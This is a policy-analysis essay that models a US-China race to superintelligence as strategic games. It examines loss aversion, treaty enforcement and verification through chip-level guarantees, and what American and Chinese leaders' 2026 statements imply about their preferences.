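The effect is also fairly small. At a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state that maximised expected value would refuse to race if the loss from catastrophe exceeded 80, and prospect theory raises that limit to about 98. At a 10 per cent chance, prospect theory lowers the limit from 400 to about 300. Under either rule, a government that thought extinction hundreds of times worse than second place would not accept a 50 per cent chance of it.

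The preference for gambling in these results comes from diminishing sensitivity and from the low weight given to moderate and large probabilities. Loss aversion does not affect the results, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies every value in the table and cancels out.

A government is also noticeably more willing to gamble if it is certain that restraint means defeat than if it is only 95 per cent sure. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the rival would stumble and the state would lose nothing by holding back, the value of holding back would rise from −57.8 to −49.1, almost the same as the value of the 50 per cent gamble, −48.3.

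### Three reference points

The same outcome can be a loss to one government and a gain to another, even when the two states agree about the risks and have the same amounts at stake.

- If both hold back, each state's position stays the same.
- A state that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 40 and a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs it 100.
- A state that holds back alone has a 90 per cent chance of losing 20 and the same 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.
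- If both race, there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise neither state's position changes.

On average, a state gains 26 if it races alone, neither gains nor loses if both hold back, loses 25 if both race, and loses 28 if it alone holds back. This ranking makes the race a prisoner's dilemma for both states.

Suppose the leader measures outcomes from its present lead, while the laggard measures them from the parity it thinks it deserves, which is 40 better than its present position. A third kind of state measures outcomes from the catastrophe, so survival in any position counts as a gain. The table gives values calculated with Tversky and Kahneman's formulas. Where both possible results are losses, the worse one gets the weight w(p) and the milder one gets 1 − w(p). Values can be compared only within a column.

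| | Average change | Leader, from its lead | Laggard, from parity | State measuring from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, races alone | 26 | −3.7 | −29.6 | 55.1 |
| R, both hold back | 0 | 0 | −57.8 | 57.5 |
| P, both race | −25 | −38.0 | −91.9 | 32.7 |
| S, holds back alone | −28 | −48.1 | −98.2 | 33.7 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony |

The leader would not race against a restrained rival. It is content with what it has, and because it is loss-averse, the possible loss of 100 outweighs a much more likely gain of 40. But it would still race against a racing rival to avoid losing its position. The laggard sees mutual restraint as a loss, because a freeze would keep it behind, so it takes the gamble that the leader refuses. If each knows the other's preferences, both race, and the leader can truthfully say that it would have stopped if the laggard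 had.

The state that measures from the catastrophe holds back whatever its rival does, because it prefers a fairly secure gain to a gamble on a larger one. The same change of reference point can also produce chicken. The earlier choice was between a certain loss of 40 and a 50 per cent chance of losing 80. Measured from the worst outcome, it becomes a choice between a certain gain of 40, worth 25.7, and a 50 per cent chance of gaining 80, worth 19.9. The state now prefers to hold back when its rival races, although only the description has changed. If it would still race against a restrained rival, it has moved from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken.

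### Loss aversion in international politics

Levy derives several hypotheses about governments from prospect theory. One is that leaders take more risks to keep their country's position than to improve it. Another is that they take excessive risks to recover what they have lost. A third is that they quickly come to see gains as theirs and take excessive risks to defend them. Levy calls this adjustment the "instant endowment effect", and his sources for it include *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1992).

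If the lead in AI changed hands, the new leader would therefore soon regard it as its own, while the old leader would still judge outcomes against the time when it was ahead. Both would believe they were defending something that belonged to them. The old leader would then have the preferences in the laggard's column and would see a freeze that the new leader found acceptable as a defeat.

Levy also expects states to share gains more readily than losses, and to leave a common resource alone more readily than contribute to one, because people mind forgoing a gain less than giving up something they already have. By the same logic, a government might be more willing to forgo a larger training run than to switch off data centres it already uses.

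*Risk-taking in international politics* (McDermott, 1998) applies prospect theory to American foreign policy and includes a chapter on the failed 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. A president who compared his position with the time before the hostages were taken was already facing a loss, so the theory would predict that he would be willing to gamble to get them back.

*Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve*, published in *Political Psychology*, examines 100 trade disputes that the United States began under Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against foreign trade practices. American policymakers were more resolute when trying to prevent losses than when seeking gains, which supports the idea that governments fight harder to keep what they have. But neither side in a trade dispute risks extinction by refusing to give way, so the result is weak evidence of whether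 a government would risk an AI catastrophe.

Levy doubts that laboratory results transfer easily to governments. One problem is that prospect theory does not predict which reference point a leader will choose. After Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, he might have come to see it as his own and refused to withdraw because that would have been a loss. Or he might still have been judging outcomes against his position before the invasion, found that position intolerable, and thought the risk of war worth taking. Both explanations fit his refusal to give way, so unless researchers have separate evidence of how a leader saw the choice, they can pick whichever reference point fits what the leader did.

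Loss aversion is also hard to identify in the AI race. An American official who wants to race might be averse to losing the lead the United States already has. Or the official might agree with Aschenbrenner that second place would be terrible by any measure, in which case ordinary cost-benefit reasoning explains the choice just as well.

A second problem is that laboratory subjects usually compare a gamble with a certain result, whereas governments usually choose between two risky options. Even a state that holds back alone faces a risk, because its rival might still cause a catastrophe. Probability weighting then makes the extra danger from a second racer seem smaller. A 10 per cent risk gets a weight of 17 per cent, but doubling the risk to 20 per cent adds only about 9 points. In the extended RAND model, chicken required a mutual race to be more than twice as dangerous as a lone race.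 With weights in place of probabilities, a lone-race risk of 5 per cent means the mutual-race risk must exceed about 16 per cent, more than three times as high. Weighting therefore makes chicken less likely when a rival racing alone is already dangerous, an effect that does not show up when the alternative is a certain loss.

The third problem is that governments are not individuals. A president, a defence ministry and a trade ministry may measure gains and losses from different reference points, and prospect theory doesn't explain how they would reach a joint decision. Levy notes that experience and incentives in markets often bring overall behaviour closer to the standard theory, even though individuals still make mistakes. He leaves open whether political institutions correct such mistakes or make them worse. Traders learn from many transactions, but a government deciding whether to race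 for superintelligence would have little comparable practice.

The experiments also used much smaller stakes. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat fee, so the gains and losses were imaginary. Levy describes a study of Chinese students who could earn three times their normal monthly income in one session. They still gave small probabilities too much weight, although the larger payments had some effect on their attitude to risk.

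### Neglecting a small risk

The conclusion that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe encourages restraint depends on people giving small probabilities extra weight. Tversky and Kahneman say that their formula fits well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, but that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. They also expect people to be cautious about unlikely losses only when the losses are not extreme. Levy finds the same inconsistency in insurance, where it is hard to predict how willing people will be to cover themselves against rare catastrophes.

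The same belief about the danger of an AI catastrophe could produce either strong caution or none, depending on whether an official treats a small probability as zero. Suppose an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the loss at 4,000, which again gives an average loss of 40. If the formula still held, racing would have a value of about −132, far worse than the −57.8 from certainly falling behind, so the official would hold back. If the official treated 1 per cent as zero, racing would seem to carry no loss.

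Governments may be more likely to neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe than the risk of floods or fires, because nobody has lived through the kind of AI catastrophe in these models. A serious accident might make the danger vivid enough for a government to overweight it instead. The evidence on rare risks does not show which response is more likely. Officials who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent may also react differently from those who put it at 1 per cent.

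### Experiments on AI as a race

Very little research directly tests how loss framing affects choices about an AI race. The closest experiment is a 2019 survey of Americans, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first quoted a national security official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI to benefit everyone.

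The respondents then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The article about staying ahead had little effect on their answers. The article quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but it did not clearly raise support for cooperation.

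This may mean that the danger of a race persuades people more than the prospect of falling behind, but the result may also depend on the wording or the speaker, because the article quoting Hawking described the same danger and had little effect. The articles also warned of war rather than misalignment. Everyone had already read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of calling AI a race. People who had just read that China was a competitor may also have needed no further reminder that the United States could fall behind.

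Many respondents did not see the two policies as alternatives. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29 per cent of those who supported cooperation also supported more military investment. A person who wants both has not yet chosen between racing and holding back, so the answers don't translate directly into a ranking of the four outcomes.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The poll presented the choice as a possible loss but had no comparison group that read about it as a possible gain, so it cannot show how much the wording mattered.

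In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, talk of losing to China may be better evidence of what wins support there than of the speaker's own reference point. Researchers could separate the two by giving officials identical outcomes and probabilities, described to some as keeping or losing a lead and to others as surviving in first or second place. They would then ask each group how it would respond to a rival that was racing.

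## What each game predicts about restraint, treaties and verification

How a government would respond to a racing rival also determines which policies could restrain that government. A rival with stag hunt preferences might copy a pause, while a rival playing chicken would take advantage of it. The table gives each game's predictions when both states rank the outcomes the same way and know that they do.

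| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply if the rival accelerates | Race | Hold back, if the rival seems unlikely to stop | Race |
| Reply if the rival pauses alone | Race | Race | Hold back, if the pause seems likely to last |
| Does a treaty enforce itself? | No | No | Yes, once each side is sure the other will comply |
| What verification must do | Catch cheating early enough for retaliation to hurt | Catch cheating and set off a penalty other than racing | Show each side that the other is complying |
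| Effect of more alarming evidence about AI | None, until it changes the game | Each state is readier to give way | Each state can tolerate more doubt about the other |

### The three equilibria of chicken

In the extended RAND model, the expected loss from catastrophe is 10 if one state races and 40 if both do, which makes the game chicken. If state B holds back, state A gets 70 by racing (T) and 60 by holding back (R). If B races, A gets 20 by racing (P) and 30 by holding back (S). So one equilibrium has only A racing, and another has only B racing.

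In the third equilibrium, the players randomise independently, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* notes. Suppose B races with probability q. A's expected payoffs are:

holding back: 60(1 − q) + 30q = 60 − 30q

racing: 70(1 − q) + 20q = 70 − 50q

These are equal when q is one half. A is then indifferent between racing and holding back, and so is B if A also races half the time. In that case both states race a quarter of the time, both hold back a quarter of the time, and one races alone the other half. Each state's expected payoff is 45. Tossing a coin to decide which one races would raise this to 50, and holding back together would raise it to 60.

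The probabilities can describe how unsure each government is about what the other will do, even though no government would decide its AI policy at random. On that reading, two states that both rank a mutual race last may still end up in one because each bet that the other would give way.

### Cheating on a treaty

The RAND example of a prisoner's dilemma has the same T, R and S as this game of chicken, but P is 50 instead of 20. In either game, a treaty under which both states hold back gives each of them 60, and a state that secretly races gets 70, so the temptation to cheat is the same.

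The two games differ in how a state responds when it discovers that its rival has cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing too raises its payoff from 30 to 50, so its threat to retaliate is easy to believe. In chicken, racing too would lower its payoff from 30 to 20, so it does better to accept second place, and a cheater that knows this has little reason to fear retaliation.

In a stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating on a rival that complies. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that a treaty in that game would not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part would be verification and assurance.

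A penalty can supply the missing incentive for restraint in the other two games. If trade sanctions reduced T, the payoff for racing alone, from 70 to 55, it would be lower than the 60 from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a stag hunt, and chicken would become harmony. The sanctions must cost the other state little enough that it would really impose them.

### The repeated RAND model

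So far the states have chosen only once. Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in each round, so a state that has been cheated can retaliate. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, repetition makes no difference. Both players will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If neither player knows which round will be the last, the prospect of future cooperation can be worth more than the gain from cheating now.

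A race to AGI differs from an ordinary repeated game because AGI arrives only once and ends the contest. In each round of the model, AGI arrives with probability 1 − p, and the countries receive the payoffs of the single-round game. With probability p it does not arrive, and they play another round. Until AGI arrives, they earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C in a round when both hold back and D when both race. A country that races alone gets F, and its rival gets E.

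Suppose the two countries hold back until either of them races, after which both race until AGI arrives. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation a "grim trigger". Let G be the gain from racing before counting the danger, which is 20 in the earlier example, and let c be the shared cost of catastrophe. Rearranging the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive, cooperation lasts if

c + (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p) × G + p × (F − D).

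The left side is what a cheater loses. Cheating starts a race that continues until AGI arrives, so the cheater is certain to incur c. It also earns D instead of C in every round before then, for an average of p ÷ (1 − p) rounds. The right side is what the cheater gains: a better chance of being first if AGI arrives before its rival can respond, and one round of extra interim returns if it doesn't.

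If we ignore interim returns and set c at 10 and G at 20, a state that cheats loses 10, and its expected gain is 20 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round. If that chance is 20 per cent, for example, the gain is only 4. The treaty lasts if the chance is below one half, even though the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma.

This calculation assumes that the victim discovers the cheating after one round. If discovery takes longer, the relevant figure is the chance that AGI arrives before the victim responds. A 20 per cent chance per round adds up to 49 per cent over three rounds and 59 per cent over four, so inspectors have three rounds to find a secret project. At 30 per cent per round, they have only one round. Aschenbrenner's worry that a country could break out of an AI treaty too easily is therefore most serious when AGI is close or inspections are slow.

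Interim returns can strengthen the treaty or make it fail. Suppose the chance of AGI is still 20 per cent a round, C is 3, D is 1 and F is 4. The left side of the condition is then 18 and the right side 6.4, so the treaty is safer than before. If C and D change places, so that two racing countries get higher returns each round than two careful ones, the left side falls to 2 and the right side to 4.8. The treaty then fails, and with these returns it would do so at any chance of AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, whether the treaty lasts depends mostly on whether careful development brings higher returns than a mutual race in the meantime.

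Repetition doesn't always help, since it worsens the competition in Root's sabotage games.

### Retaliation when mutual racing is the worst outcome

Abraham and colleagues say in a footnote that their condition assumes a country does better to race if its rival will race indefinitely. In Chicken, the country does better to hold back in that case. The table compares the two games when AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each round, there are no interim returns, and the victim discovers the cheating after one round. The last two rows give the victim's expected payoff if AGI has not yet arrived.

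| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Each state, if both comply | 60 | 60 |
| Cheater, if the victim retaliates | 54 | 38 |
| Cheater, if the victim concedes | 70 | 70 |
| Victim, if it retaliates and the cheater keeps racing | 50 | 20 |
| Victim, if it concedes | 30 | 30 |

Retaliation hurts the cheater more in chicken, even though the figure of 38 is based on the cheater backing down once the victim starts racing. But the victim must be willing to risk a payoff of 20 when it could have 30. Whether the treaty survives depends on which side each state expects to back down.

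The threat may still deter cheating if it is only partly believable. In this example, a state would not cheat if it thought there was more than a 31 per cent chance that the victim would race and refuse to back down. The victim could also race and demand that the cheater hold back. If both accepted this, neither would gain by changing its choice, and the cheater would get only 30. But a cheater with a head start has little reason to agree.

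### What inspectors would have to see

Verification is especially difficult for AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology needs recognisable facilities and has few civilian uses, whereas civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often work in the same way. Inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. A state that was complying fully might still refuse them entry, and a rival with stag hunt preferences could take the refusal as a reason to race.

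Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance with distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The distinction would help states limit military uses, but they could not use it to tell whether anyone was racing, because a company could build a dangerous superintelligence for civilian purposes.

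Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building verification into AI chips. Each chip would have a secure processor that could make checkable claims about the chip's past or future work. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor for the same chip, which would lock if the processors disagreed.

An international body would also closely examine a random sample of finished chips. If it tested one chip in a thousand, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a tampered batch of 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance with a batch of 5,000. Sampling works well against a state that wants to train a forbidden model, because training takes many chips. It works less well against theft, since an attacker might need to compromise only one chip to copy a powerful model out of the system.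 Aarne and Petrie also expect states to need intelligence agencies to search for secret factories and stockpiles of ordinary chips.

Besides reporting on its work, such a chip could enforce rules by blocking forbidden training jobs. Reports might be enough in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, where a country can gain by cheating, blocking is more useful because it prevents the breach, so the victim doesn't have to punish it. Governments may not know which they need because they may not know which game they are in. Acharya and Ramsay model countries that are slightly unsure whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

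### More alarming evidence about AI

In the RAND example of a prisoner's dilemma, evidence of danger doesn't change a country's best choice until the shared loss from a catastrophe passes 20 and the game becomes a stag hunt. Further evidence then makes restraint more robust. If the loss doubles from 30 to 60, the highest chance of the rival racing that a country can accept and still choose restraint rises from one in three to two in three.

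Like Tan, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, instead argues that states will race even when a catastrophe is likely, because not racing would guarantee defeat. But evidence that alarms both governments also makes the rival more likely to stop.

In chicken, making a mutual race more dangerous can reduce the overall danger. Suppose new evidence raises the expected loss from catastrophe from 40 to 60 when both states race, while the expected loss when only one races stays at 10. P then falls from 20 to zero. In the equilibrium where the states randomise, each now races a quarter of the time instead of half, and both race one time in sixteen. The average loss from catastrophe halves, from 15 to 7.5.

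It would be unwise to rely on this. If only A learned that a mutual race was worse than it had thought, then by the same mathematics B would race less often and A as often as before, because each state's probability of racing has to leave the other indifferent between its options. Real governments may not behave that way, since one would expect A to slow down if it were the one that had become more afraid.

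### Which game each policy assumes

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to calm arms races driven by different preferences. Whether proposals for AI would work also depends on what the rival wants, though their supporters rarely say which game they assume.

A verified treaty suits a stag hunt best. It can also work in a prisoner's dilemma if inspections are fast and retaliation is believable, and in chicken if the victim of a violation would be willing to impose penalties. It doesn't help in deadlock, because both states prefer racing to mutual restraint.

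Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with other countries. Slowing down alone makes sense in a harmony game whatever the rival does, and in a stag hunt if the rival is likely to follow. In chicken, it is the best response to a rival that will not stop, but it encourages that rival to keep going. In a prisoner's dilemma, it leaves the state worse off than racing would, whatever the rival does. These predictions apply to slowing down, and some safety work may not slow a state at all.

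Keeping a lead appeals to people who think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because they expect the rival to race anyway and hope to use some of the lead to work on safety. In chicken, a laggard might also give way if the lead is large and visible. In a stag hunt, trying to keep the lead could frighten a laggard into racing when it would otherwise have held back.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a four-element strategy of mutual restraint and resilience that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium".

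- The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and cooperate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States gathers as much intelligence as it can on foreign AI progress and on early signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It prepares society for AI-related attacks and accidents, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for disaster recovery. It also disperses and defends its AI facilities so that nobody can disable them in a first strike.

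Mazarr offers this as an alternative to the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. He doubts the threat would work, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other without using nuclear weapons, and because governments would have no obvious threshold for when to attack. He also thinks Hendrycks and colleagues misread the Cold War. In his view, nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first, whereas a standing threat of sabotage would keep both sides ready to strike first.

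Mazarr's strategy depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one country control over the other. If he is right, coming first is worth less. In the RAND example, the gain from racing falls from 20 to 8 when the gap between first and second place narrows from 80 to 32. With a shared cost of 10, this turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which reassurance can work. If a sudden breakthrough is possible, promises not to attack would leave most of the incentive to race in place. Even on his own assumptions, Mazarr asks mainly for restraint from attack, and China might see continued investment as racing.

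Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal, also for RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under this strategy, the United States would try to avoid disaster however the race went, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The plan does not require China to hold back, which is an advantage if China is in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

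Resilience changes a country's own ranking only if it helps more in some outcomes than in others. If it protects a country equally whether it races or not, S and P rise together and fear stays the same. If it mainly protects a country that has fallen behind, S may rise above P, turning a stag hunt into harmony or a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Another RAND paper suggests that countries good at managing AI risks could gain a strategic advantage as incidents become more common. But resilience can make racing more attractive. If better defences halved the shared loss in a catastrophe, from 30 to 15 in the RAND example, they would turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Defences against a rival's weapons also might not stop a misaligned superintelligence.

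Commitments also have different effects in each game. In the example of chicken, a state that irreversibly commits to racing before its rival chooses gets 70 and leaves the rival with 30, but if both commit at once, each gets 20. In a stag hunt the same commitment backfires, because the rival responds by racing. A promise to hold back as long as the rival does would be more useful in a stag hunt. It would also be more useful in a prisoner's dilemma if both states could bind themselves to it. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would help both cooperation and coercion.

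### Observations that would tell the games apart

Much of the evidence people cite about the AI race fits all three games. Two states might both race because racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma), because neither trusts the other to stop (a stag hunt), or because each expects the other to give way (chicken). A post from AI Impacts warns that people who take the rush to build AI as proof that racing is worthwhile may assume that others are committed to the race and give up on coordination. A government's support for a treaty also fits all three games, since states in each game prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A refusal to pause alone fits all three too, if the government doubts that its rival would follow.

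Two responses would be more revealing. If a government can verify that its rival has stopped and expects the stop to last, it stops too if it has stag hunt preferences, but keeps racing in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. If it becomes convinced that its rival will never stop, it slows down in chicken and keeps racing in the other two games. Together, the responses would show whether greed and fear are each positive or negative, which would distinguish the three games from one another and from harmony.

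It is hard to find a case in which a government changes its mind only about its rival. A state that slows down after a serious AI accident may have learned that racing alone is too dangerous, which is a reason to stop in harmony or a stag hunt as well as in chicken. Discovering a rival's secret data centre would be a better test, because it would reveal the rival's intentions without much changing estimates of how dangerous the technology is. A government that responded by cutting back its own programme would look like it was playing chicken, unless it had also run short of money or chips.

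## What American and Chinese leaders and publics say they prefer

Governments do not publish rankings of the four outcomes, but their officials make remarks that imply partial rankings. The most informative comparison would be between mutual racing (P) and holding back alone (S), because it distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from chicken, but most official remarks about AI compare something else.

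### American leaders on winning and losing

In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. This ranks racing alone above holding back alone (T > S). A state in any of the five games can have that preference, not only a committed racer. It rules out only harmony in Oye's narrow sense, in which a state would rather hold back alone than race alone. Cruz also seems to assume that the robots would obey whoever built them, since it would hardly matter which country they came from if they had escaped control.

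According to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, Cruz said that China was going at full speed without safety limits and that the United States was only about six months ahead. He argued that if the government shut down the American industry, China would catch up in six months, take a big lead and leave the United States without the tools to defend itself. Cruz assumes that China will race, so he is comparing P with S, and he prefers P. Fear is therefore positive, which rules out chicken and harmony. He did not say what the United States should do if China stopped, so a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and deadlock all remain possible.

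Cruz said in June that whichever country wins the AI race will get trillions of dollars of investment and millions of jobs, and that "their values will suffuse AI", in remarks quoted in Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026). He expects Chinese AI to spread surveillance and social control. Yet he also told CNN that AI needs "substantially more regulation" and called the recent warnings "scary as hell", according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*. These positions are compatible if he has in mind rules that would barely slow AI development.

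On 14 September, President Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and also wrote that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The slogan is about the value of winning, not the risk of catastrophe. If he meant the hoax claim literally, he thinks catastrophe is impossible, and the game is then deadlock if waiting has any drawback. He probably thinks it does, because he told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the technology was "almost completely good".

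Some of his other remarks fit this reading less well. In the same November speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he accepted that some regulation was necessary and said that winning would help to address the risks. That resembles Tan's saviour premium, the extra reason a state has to be first if it trusts itself to be more careful than its rival. But when an interviewer asked Trump about dangerous robots, he answered that the United States would always have something to stop them. A leader who is sure of this sees almost no risk of losing control, and so has little reason to give up speed for safety.

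### Xi's warnings and Beijing's refusal to slow down

Chinese leaders talk about loss of control more openly. President Xi Jinping warned of it in June 2026 and said in July that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. He repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

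The warnings suggest that Xi sees the risk of catastrophe as a drawback of racing, but they don't show how much weight he gives it, so they are consistent with all of the games. They also don't show whose systems worry him. A government that mainly feared the United States losing control of its AI would want the United States to slow down but might see no need to slow down itself.

Beijing has rejected calls for a slower pace. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing views the idea as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Beijing some grounds for this view in September, when he called for slower development but also urged the United States and its partners to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". A slowdown on those terms would leave China in second place. China's Foreign Ministry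 responded on 14 September that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI.

Trump attacked the idea on the same day, calling the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and saying that only China was happy about them. Each government described restraint as helping the other. Neither was responding to an offer of verified mutual restraint, so their statements are poor evidence of how either ranks R.

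A government refuses to slow down if racing is its best reply to what it expects from its rival. If Beijing expects the United States to race, its refusal suggests that it prefers a mutual race to slowing down alone (P > S). If it expects the United States to slow down, its refusal suggests that it prefers racing alone to a mutual slowdown (T > R), since China could use the time to catch up. Harmony is the only game in which neither preference holds.

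| Statement, taken at face value | What it implies | Games still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz prefers American killer robots to Chinese ones | T > S | All five |
| Cruz says stopping alone would be terrible | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock |
| Trump calls an AI catastrophe a hoax | T > R and P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock |
| Xi warns of loss of control | Racing has a cost of unknown size | All five |
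| Beijing refuses to slow down | T > R or P > S | All except harmony |

Outside observers can be equally unclear about how the two countries rank the outcomes. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore wrote in February that the United States and China "face a prisoner's dilemma", in which both would be safer with restraint but each accelerates to avoid falling victim to the other. His description also fits a stag hunt. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if each country would accelerate even if the other stopped.

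### Audiences at home and abroad

The statements also serve other purposes. The American Conservative suggests that Cruz's interest in regulation may have to do with the 2028 presidential election. Vice President J.D. Vance, the Republican favourite, has compared predictions of disaster to a "Trojan horse" for harmful regulation, and several possible challengers hope to win voters who dislike the technology industry. A senator considering a run might call for tighter rules to win votes, whatever he thought about the danger, and might talk about beating China for much the same reason.

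Leaders also adjust what they say when they are about to negotiate. Trump was asked on 16 November about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, and said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. Advanced chips were among the most closely watched issues before the Shenzhen summit, but they did not appear in his opening remarks to Xi or in the Chinese account of the meeting.

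Company calls for restraint are even weaker evidence. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all spoke in favour of pacing AI development on 12 and 13 September, and Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. A company might want a slower race because it fears its own systems, or because rules for everyone would stop competitors from overtaking it. Either way, a foreign government cannot infer from the company's wishes what Washington would do.

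A president's own promises may not last either. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and quotes the economist Guo Shan as saying Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. A Chinese official estimating whether the United States will hold back also has to consider what the next Congress and the next president will want.

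### From the September accord to the Shenzhen summit

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so his later claim that "Whoever wins SI wins" does not necessarily refer to systems far cleverer than people. China's State Council confirmed both arrangements the next day in nearly the same words, but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised the next exchange by November, while the State Council specified in November.

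The dialogue went further than the two governments had in May. After a summit in Beijing that month, China said the leaders had agreed to hold AI talks, but the White House did not confirm this.

States in any of the five games could want such a channel. Even in deadlock, where both states prefer racing to mutual restraint, each would want a warning if the other's system escaped. Using the channel would reveal more about a state's preferences than setting it up, because a state in a close race has reason to hide its failures.

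On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to police themselves, and the terms covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) lists Amodei and Musk among those who spoke to reporters alongside Trump that day, about two weeks after both had supported a slower pace. An auditor might find problems that delay a model, but the terms don't commit the United States to slow down, with or without China. Accepting them is therefore as consistent with the preferences of a country in a prisoner's dilemma as with those of one in a stag hunt.

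Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even intense rivals can share safety methods. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains from its rival losing control, so even a state determined to win has a reason to share what it knows about preventing that.

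Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

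Export controls slow the rival, and these models assume that every state prefers its rival to hold back, so a United States with the preferences of any of the five games could want them. They are riskier in a stag hunt, because China might take them as proof that the United States intends to race, and respond by racing too. A United States with stag hunt preferences would impose them only if it already expected China to race, or thought they would slow China down more than they provoked it to speed up.

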